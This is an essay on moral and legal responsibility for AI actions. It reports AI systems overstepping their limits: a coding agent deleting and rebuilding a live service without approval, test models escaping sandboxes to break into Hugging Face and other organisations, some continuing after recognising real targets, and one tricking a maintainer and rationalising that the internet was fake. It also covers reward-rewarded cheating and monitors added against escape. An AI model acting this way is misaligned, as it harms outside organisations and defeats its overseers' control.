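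People can sometimes improve the results of a system that is much better than they are, as in the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues studied. But those players could see the fire and understood what each action the AI offered would do.

A supervisor is responsible for mistakes she could have been expected to catch or look into, but some of her responsibility begins before she starts supervising. Van den Hoven argues that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this duty may be to blame for a collision even if he could no longer avoid it when it happened. Someone who agrees to supervise a system she knows she cannot supervise is in a similar position.

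### Holding a veto

A father running beside his son's bicycle has something like a veto. He leaves the riding to his son and takes over only if something goes wrong. This works because he is bigger, stronger and better at balancing. If they changed places, the boy could run alongside but could not hold his father up.

A veto over a more capable system is useful mainly when refusing is safe and the person has some sign that something is wrong. The authority could have kept its old grid, so refusing the plan would have been safe, though expensive. A few years later, the engineers who knew how to run the old grid might have retired. The authority could still refuse a plan then, but doing so would be dangerous because nobody could run the grid without the system.

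Someone with a veto is responsible for failing to use it, but only if using it would have helped and there was a reason to. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is to blame unless the swimmer was too far out to reach. A veto also doesn't let its holder choose something better. A person who can only accept or reject a system's plans for a city may accept a poor one because rejecting it would leave the city without a plan.

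### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company that made it.

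Medsker and Virmani give an example from December 2025. Engineers at Amazon had a coding agent called Kiro fix a defect in a service that shows cloud customers what they are spending. The agent concluded that the best solution was to delete the working system and rebuild it, and did so without asking anyone. Customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes, but it had designed the rule for human engineers and not extended it to the agent.

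Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, so Medsker and Virmani go too far when they say that no human could have prevented it. Amazon's explanation accurately names the cause closest to the engineer but leaves out the agent's bad judgement and the missing rule. Whoever decided that the agent did not need a second approval had at least as much control over the outcome as the engineer did.

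One test of whether someone is in a moral crumple zone is whether a competent person in the same job, with the same information and time, would probably have prevented the harm. If not, someone else is to blame, or no one is. More capable systems will make this situation more common, because companies can keep a person in a job after it has become impossible to do well. Medsker and Virmani add that such people get little credit for the failures they prevent.

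### Living with the results

Everyone affected by a system has a role even if they have no part in running it. Coeckelbergh calls them the "patients" of responsibility, meaning the people to whom others owe reasons. The people in the hospital had no control over the plan, and so no responsibility for it. As voters or customers, people can also influence which systems an authority uses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that they could lose even this influence, without any machine trying to take it from them:

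1. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Companies have strong incentives to replace people with it, and use their growing wealth to win political and public support for doing so.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.
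4. States can also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for people to organise against these changes.
5. People could therefore lose their influence over society, even if each AI system does what its designers intended.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption. The criticism is fair, because if AI disrupted economies and governments badly enough, it might also disrupt the investment and cooperation that its development depends on, and people might regain some influence. But the interruption would have to come early enough, and people would have to use it well. A company that has replaced its accountants with software, for example, would not rehire them just because the software stopped improving.

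The third step is open to doubt too. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. This shows that people can keep influence without being economically useful. But retired people live among workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation the state still needs, so their example doesn't show that people could keep influence if almost nobody were economically useful.

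If people lost control in this way, it would be hard to say who was responsible, because each decision that led to it might be reasonable. A shop that replaces its cashiers to survive has not disempowered humanity. Governments have more control over the overall result than shops do, so they would be more to blame for ignoring it while they could still change it.

John Danaher, who described the retribution gap, fears that as machines do more for people, people will become mainly moral patients, receiving good or bad treatment but doing little themselves. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally, such as a baby or a dog. Adults are both moral patients and moral agents. Losing much of that agency would matter even if machines treated people well, because people value their lives partly for what they do in them, and because free societies rely on citizens who can take responsibility.

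Machines can take over work without having this effect. A washing machine does a task for its owner without making her less of a moral agent, and may leave her more time to look after a sick friend. The danger is greater when a machine takes over deciding what to do, as it did for the woman whose assistant planned her friendships. She might see more people than before but lose the ability to notice for herself when someone needs her. People who rarely make difficult decisions are also poorly prepared to take back control when a machine fails.

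### Whether the officials were in control

The three officials had guidance control over their signatures, but not over how the plan distributed power. They can therefore be blamed for relying on a plan that nobody could understand, as they could be for deciding by coin toss, but not for the flaw in the plan.

They also had less control than their role suggested, since none of them could veto the plan alone. If the authority now names the three as the people responsible for the deaths, it is using them as a moral crumple zone. More of the blame belongs to the managers who gave them that role, set the goal without mentioning hospitals and let the system run the grid when nobody understood what it might do.

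## How companies, courts and legislators have assigned responsibility so far

In the summer of 2026, three organisations had to explain publicly why AI systems they were testing had attacked outsiders. Lawsuits followed, and some rely on laws that legislators had written for such cases.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and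 broke in to get them. The models "were told to hack", as KQED put it, but not to break into another company.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that in six of them Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

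The third report, which the UK's AI Security Institute published on 4 August, covers the episode in which Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm, partly because a human reviewer had refused the malicious code.

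### Whom the organisations treated as the one who acted

All three organisations said the models acted. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident "was driven by a combination of OpenAI models", which went to extreme lengths to pass a test. This language is accurate, though a critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* thinks AI companies benefit from it because it makes their products sound like science fiction. It isn't necessarily an attempt to shift blame, but a company that reports what its models did still has to explain why its safeguards were so weak.

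California, which sued OpenAI in November, describes the same events very differently. Its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls them "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as fantasy. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The two descriptions are compatible, since California's is about who is responsible and the other is about who acted. California's wording would mislead only if it suggested that someone at OpenAI had picked the target.

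Anthropic changed its account within a month. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to people's mistakes in setting up the tests, and less to the models' values. On that account, Claude was a little like Saunders's wife with the poisoned apple, since it did not know that its targets were real. This fits the early part of most of the runs. But in all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was fake, partly because the date was 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Only a newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

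By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two faults in the models alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These faults would be a poor excuse for a person. A man who wants to break into a house and talks himself into believing it is a film set is still to blame for the burglary. He would have a better excuse if the police had told him it was a film set, and Claude's testers had told it something similar. The models' faults did not reduce Anthropic's responsibility, because Anthropic trained the models. It suspects that flawed training tasks, some of which rewarded cheating, contributed to the incidents.

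The UK AI Security Institute was the most direct about its own part. Its *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute's design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, it had also made a mistake that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. This account is close to the view that people are at fault for risks they create beforehand, although the institute says it did not expect behaviour this severe.

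### Who apologised, who paid and what changed

None of the three organisations' statements contains an apology or an offer of compensation. Anthropic came nearest to accepting responsibility when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The "as if" commits Anthropic to repairs without admitting fault. It was following the engineering custom of the blameless postmortem, in which people describe what went wrong without blaming anyone, so that staff will report mistakes freely. The custom makes sense inside a company, but an outsider whose systems the company's models have broken into did not agree to it and may reasonably want to know whose fault it was.

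Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He still asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

All three organisations changed how they test models:

- OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved and tightened controls on its research systems, at some cost to the speed of its research.
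- Anthropic paused the riskiest tests and built a monitor that stops a run if the model tries to get out. It also asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that might turn out to be false.
- The AI Security Institute now requires a reason for giving a model internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

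Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections before the tests, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Neither precaution requires predicting what a model will do, so the models' unpredictability is a weak excuse if such simple measures would have stopped them.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its central claim, quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST says responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access.

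One of the laws the suit relies on forbids "knowingly" accessing someone else's computers without permission, which raises the question of who knew. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face as part of her job, a court could usually treat her knowledge as the company's, but an AI agent is not an employee. LASST alleges both that the agents knew what they were doing and that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The second allegation fits existing law better but is harder to prove, because staff could test a model carelessly without knowing that it would break into another company. If a court accepted the first allegation, a company could be liable for what its machine knew, even if no person there knew it and the machine was not a moral agent. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

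California filed its own suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluting a river. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* that the state wants the court to impose financial penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and blog posts. If so, OpenAI failed to account for its actions, whether or not the court finds it to blame for the nuisance. OpenAI describes its efforts to understand the problem as "extensive and transparent".

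The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". What other companies do is some evidence of what reasonable care requires, but sharing a problem with them does not excuse OpenAI. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI should have expected it.

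### California's ban on blaming the machine

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts traces the reasoning to an observation made at IBM in 1979 that if computers cannot be accountable, the people behind them must be.

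*Civil Code section 1714.46*, reproduced on Public.Law, keeps responsibility with people and in effect prevents a machine's choice from counting as an intervening act. It does not make anyone automatically liable. It still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", and a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove every part of the claim.

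Suppose the power authority were in California and the patients' families sued. AB 316 would bar both the authority and the developer from arguing that the system acted on its own. Each could still argue that the other was more at fault and that nobody could have foreseen the outage. With a superhuman system, this last argument is nearly the same as the one AB 316 bars. As in English law, much will therefore depend on how broadly courts describe the harm that people should have foreseen.

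### Dividing fault by percentage

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle that a young couple were standing next to. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

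McGee settled with the plaintiffs, while Tesla went to trial and argued that he alone was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. According to CBT News, the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending that August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises a brief supporting Tesla, which argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

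The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility only among people and companies, and assigned no percentage to the car. Courts need such percentages to divide compensation, but they do not measure blame. The jury seems to have recognised this. If Tesla's $42.6 million was 33 per cent of the compensation, the total was about $129 million. Tesla has to pay nearly twice that amount, although the jury considered McGee twice as much at fault, because it also owes punitive damages, the part of the award most closely tied to blame.

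The jury understandably put most of the fault on McGee. A competent driver in the same car would have watched the road and braked, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. Even if the power authority's officials had read every page of the plan attentively, they could still have missed the danger. A jury that followed the reasoning in *Benavides* might therefore put less of the fault on them and more on the authority and the developer. The case leaves open what a jury should do when no person could have prevented the harm at the last moment.

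### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they decide whether it was defective.

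This comes close to Goetze's view that makers should take responsibility even when they are not at fault. The families of the hospital patients could sue the developer without explaining exactly how the plan failed, which may be impossible. But a maker can still escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence suits a drug with a side effect that no test could have found, but for a superhuman system it could cover almost any serious flaw, since the system's reasoning may be beyond human science. Courts could limit the defence by asking whether another AI system could have found the flaw.

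The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and a model that a company is still testing in-house is not yet on the market. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and sellers, so it would not usually apply to an organisation that only uses a system, such as the power authority.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against users. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to what the AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family trying to show that a deployer was careless therefore still depends on its own country's law.

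### Giving machines legal duties

None of these laws places any duties on the machine itself. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose an alternative. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that societies assign to solve practical problems, and argue that these can be assigned separately. For example, a legislature could let an AI system sign contracts and let courts sanction it, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

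Willem Fourie's typology supports this kind of separation because it distinguishes legal agency from moral agency. A company may have only legal agency, whereas a Roman slave could plainly do wrong but had almost no legal standing. Making an AI system liable would therefore not imply that it was morally at fault, and a system that was at fault might have no legal duties.

The main objection is Bryson's worry that companies would hide behind their machines. Roman masters had similar protection. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and the slave's creditors could often recover no more than the fund contained. Owners can also use companies this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the company that owned it had almost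 nothing to pay damages with. An AI developer could similarly set up each of its systems as a legal person with a small bank account.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI systems can reply that the machine's liability could be added to the company's instead of replacing it. A legislature could require each system to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do, and make the developer pay for any harm beyond that. This answers the objection but removes much of the reason for the proposal, since victims who can sue a rich developer gain little from suing its software as well. Legal personhood would be most useful where there is no one else to sue, as when a system keeps running on rented computers after its owner has disappeared. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting courts seize a ship to pay claims against it.

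If California made AI systems legal entities, it would have to be careful with AB 316, which lets defendants point to the fault of any other "person or entity". A developer might then ask the jury to put 90 per cent of the fault on the system, and so bring back the excuse that AB 316 was meant to abolish.

### Systems too capable to punish

A fine works on someone who would mind paying it and cannot avoid it. It might deter a superhuman system with its own bank account if the system needed the money for its goals. But the system might also hide money better than any court could find it, or behave well only while someone was checking. A threat to switch it off is only as credible as people's ability to do so. Legal duties for machines would therefore work best on systems capable enough to trade but too weak to escape a court, and worst on a superintelligence.

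AB 316, the European directive and the *Benavides* verdict avoid this weakness because they put pressure on people, and a developer can fear a lawsuit however clever its system is. But this pressure is limited, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering an experiment that would earn it $5 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $50 billion, so the company should not go ahead. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own average cost is only $1 billion, and it would run the experiment if it cared only about money.

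Compulsory insurance would normally help, because insurers would charge for the whole risk, but it may not be available on this scale. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites this warning. Four organisations brought the suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

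Penalties also depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models but could not tell whose they were, and Anthropic's models broke into two organisations that did not notice until Anthropic told them. A more capable system might leave fewer traces, and its developer might not know what it had done.

These limits are a good reason to act before the harm, as the American lawsuits try to do by asking courts to order companies to change how they work. Judges know less about AI than the companies do, so their orders may forbid the wrong thing. But a court or regulator could at least require the power authority to install generators in every hospital before it handed the grid over to the system. Once the authority could no longer run the grid without the system, a court could still fine it, but an order to switch off the system might cut power to every hospital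 in the region.

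## Who gets the credit for discoveries made by machines

The people behind an AI system have a reason to say it acted alone when it does harm, and to stress their own part when it does something admirable. Mathematics is a good field for studying credit, because in 2026 machines solved problems that no human had solved. Computers can check many of the proofs, so people argue more about who deserves credit for a result than about whether it is correct.

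### Who beat Kasparov

Dennett thinks that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Garry Kasparov, because none of the designers found the winning moves. While Kasparov was attacking its king, the computer used a move to capture a distant pawn, having calculated that it was safe to do so. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, would never have dared to make that move. Dennett is happy to congratulate Campbell's team, but only as one might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when Kasparov wins.

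Nobody credits a metal detector for finding buried coins, because the person holding it chooses where to search and what to dig up. Deep Blue, by contrast, chose each move from many possible ones, and its designers could not have told it which to choose.

This kind of credit only identifies who did something. Dennett imagines a grandmaster who deliberately loses a game to save a life, an act that would deserve moral praise. Deep Blue could not have considered doing that, so it can get credit for winning without deserving praise for its character.

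### Three proofs from 2026

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof shows that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds, even when the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth outside force acts on it. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Clay problem. It shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between subatomic particles, exists as a consistent mathematical theory.

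The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster methods for two textbook problems: deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM), and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP). Computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the assumption that no substantially faster methods existed.

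| | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills | 3SUM and shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | The Clay Institute, in 2000 | Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description | Computer scientists, decades ago |
| Who found the proof | About 10,000 AI agents, in 88 hours | OpenAI's models | An unreleased Anthropic model |
| Who checked it | GPT-6 Astra, using the proof-checking program Lean | Lean and a committee of five experts | The two authors, then an Anthropic model using Lean |
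| Who signed it | "OpenAI" | OpenAI submitted it | Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams |
| Who got the credit | OpenAI, though others stress earlier human work | OpenAI, though the committee found earlier work poorly credited | Claude for the algorithm, the authors for improving and explaining it |

OpenAI's researchers did more than Kasparov's teachers could during a match. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always flows smoothly and others that smooth flow can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between the groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort cost "millions of dollars".

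They were like the leaders of an expedition who pay for it, choose the mountain and send climbers to the most promising ridge. They deserve credit for that, but they did not make the climb. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the agents with finding the breakdown, but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, while Scientific American wrote that the "someone" who had solved the problem was a company.

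### Credit for earlier ideas

The main quarrel over Navier–Stokes concerns people outside OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several companies' AI models to study related equations. According to the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Buckmaster credits the basic strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it.

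OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Buckmaster believes OpenAI's system followed the same strategy, while Alpöge thinks the proof looks more like a different one that the pair had. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

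Even if nobody saw anything private, some of the credit belongs to mathematicians who had already published related work. In *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society's leaders say that the proof follows a strategy closely related to published work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, which OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the strategy there. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

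Dennett's test does not cover credit for originating an idea. A chess player who wins with an opening that someone else invented still gets the full point, whereas mathematicians also honour whoever came up with the idea behind a proof.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of the committee that examined the proof. A computer could confirm that the formal proof was valid, but people had to decide whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that the earlier work behind the proof "is not properly credited".

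OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". That may explain the missing credits, but OpenAI chose to release the manuscripts and could have asked someone to add the credits. Nobody seems to blame the model for leaving them out, even though people credit it with the proof.

### A discovery that nobody asked for

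The 3SUM result fits Dennett's argument best. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic methods whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found an algorithm that made the problem easier, in a session with no human input. No person, then, earned any credit that comes from choosing the question. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

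Claude adapted a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which used an algebraic identity found by Arnold Schönhage. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences.

They write in their abstract that Claude "discovered the algorithm" and that they "take full responsibility for this paper". These statements are consistent. A mathematician who edits a dead colleague's notebooks credits the colleague with the theorems and is still responsible for mistakes in the edition.

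### What prizes and journals recognise

The Clay Institute's rules allow it to recognize people who did not write the winning proof. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes a passage saying that the institute may recommend including "the author of prior work in the award". The same user imagines the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa because, in the user's view, the institute cannot give it to AI. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes* (2026) reports that the institute will not validate the solution for at least two years. OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the prize. Giving the money to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would be a reasonable way to reward the most important human contribution, but it would not mean that they had found the proof.

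People listed as authors on a paper normally get the credit for it and answer for its mistakes. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, cited in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), likewise give authors the primary responsibility for correctness. Under rules like these, a machine cannot be listed as an author, however much it contributed.

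One party can therefore do the research while another takes responsibility for it. For *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (Akiyama, 2026), Akiyama chose the problem and gave continuing instructions, while AI models did the initial mathematical research, built the formal proof and prepared the text. Akiyama is the only author and remains responsible for the paper. Readers can see from the name whom to ask about an error, but they have to read the disclosure to learn who had the ideas.

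Other mathematicians use disclosures to protect their own credit. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) states that its authors had their main ideas by February 2026, before the latest AI breakthroughs, and lists talks at which they presented them. It also names the seven lemmas and propositions that AI models helped to prove. Such a list is more useful than a general statement that the authors used AI. Alpöge similarly credited Claude with a particular step when he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

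Listing a company as the only author is a poor way to assign either credit or responsibility. In the Belgian Mathematical Society's article, an anonymous researcher objects that the name "OpenAI" hides who contributed what to the Navier–Stokes proof. The name also gives readers no particular person to ask about the work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts under its own name in October, about half of them unverified at the time. A company can promise to correct mistakes, but it can explain a proof only if someone there has understood it.

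### The achievement gap

In 2021 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation creates achievement gaps, in which something good happens but no person has done enough to count it as their achievement. These are the reverse of responsibility gaps. Danaher and Nyholm think achievement gaps matter because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

*Beyond Responsibility*, the programme of a 2026 workshop at FAU, a German university, outlines the replies. Daniel Tigard denies that there is such a gap. P. H. Kieval would fill it by crediting the machine with the achievements. Daniela Vacek rejects this and suggests that people can share in achievements collectively or vicariously, perhaps as a club's staff share in a match they did not play.

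The 3SUM result gives Vacek some support. Over several decades, researchers had shown that many problems were connected, so that a faster method for one would give faster methods for others. They had mostly used these connections as evidence that the problems were all hard. When Claude found its algorithm, the same connections led to faster methods for a family of problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this "a great success" for their field, and many people share the credit for it.

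Yet sharing in a result does not make up for what an individual loses when a machine finds it first. Chess players still enjoy beating one another even though computers play better than any of them. Mathematicians lose more, because much of the point of their work is to discover something nobody knew.

### Less credit, the same blame

A person who uses AI may earn less credit for good results and still get the blame for bad ones. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and others called this a credit–blame asymmetry in 2023. A user who gets a brilliant essay from a chatbot with a one-line request has done little to be proud of, but is at fault if the essay contains a dangerous medical error and they publish it unread.

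In 2024, Earp and colleagues tested how about 1,800 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore assigned credit and blame for text written with AI. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good text if the AI model had been trained on the user's own earlier writing. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the user, with a partial exception in China.

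The asymmetry may look inconsistent:

1. If users deserve little credit for what an AI system produces, that is because the system did it and they did not.
2. People are not to blame for what they did not do.
3. Users therefore deserve little blame for what the system produces.

The second step doesn't follow, because users can be to blame for what they did themselves, such as publishing the text unread. Credit usually requires skill or effort, but carelessness is enough for blame. Someone who forwards a joke, for example, gets no credit for its wit but can be blamed for sending a cruel one to a grieving friend.

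People judged one another this way long before they used AI. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme did harm, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When it did good, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the blame he deserved in the first case at 4.8 and the praise he deserved in the second at 1.4. The gap between blame and praise is reasonable, since not caring is a fault whether the result is good or bad.

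The asymmetry between credit and blame is unfair when it treats the same contribution differently. If an editor would be to blame for missing a machine's error, she deserves credit for catching it. It would also be unfair to blame a careful user for a harm that no care could have prevented.

Companies can be inconsistent in the other direction. OpenAI said that its models drove the attack on Hugging Face and that its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, but it put only its own name on the proof. If building and running the agents makes their discovery OpenAI's, it also makes their break-in OpenAI's. The company could reply that it asked for the proof but never asked for that break-in, though this reply is weaker because it had told the models to hack.

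To be consistent, anyone who thinks that Claude discovered the algorithm should also accept that Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer, and not dismiss the attempt as something that merely happened to a tool. But these actions do not make Claude virtuous or Mythos 5 blameworthy, because moral praise and moral blame both require a moral agent. Anyone who thinks a machine could deserve gratitude for saving lives, and not just admiration for its skill, should therefore accept that a machine could also deserve blame for taking lives.

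### If the plan had worked

Suppose the power authority's plan had cut costs and outages, and no hospital had lost power. The system would deserve the credit for devising the plan, since nobody at the authority could have. The three officials would deserve very little, because they signed a plan they did not understand without asking about the hospitals. They would also deserve some criticism, since they would have been just as careless as in the case where patients died.

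By contrast, an official who had insisted on a working generator at every hospital before signing would deserve credit for making the plan safe to try, even if she had contributed nothing to the plan itself and the generators never had to run.

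## How fiction has placed agency between people and superior machines

Science fiction writers have long imagined AI systems that run whole societies, though no real system does. The computer HAL 9000 commands only a spaceship, and an astronaut disconnects it. In two stories from the 1940s and 1950s and two later novels, machines run economies or whole worlds, and nobody can disconnect them. The machines in these works mean well and are far more capable than people, but their three writers disagree about who is responsible for what happens.

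### Protection that nobody can refuse

Jack Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" (first published in Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) soon after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when he worried that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household robots in a small town. A rival shop opens, staffed by graceful black machines called humanoids, all controlled by one great brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

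The humanoids take over politely. They offer every home a free trial, and people then sign over their property in exchange for the service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business, a humanoid replies that he has no choice but may consult a lawyer. After he drives through a red light, another tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

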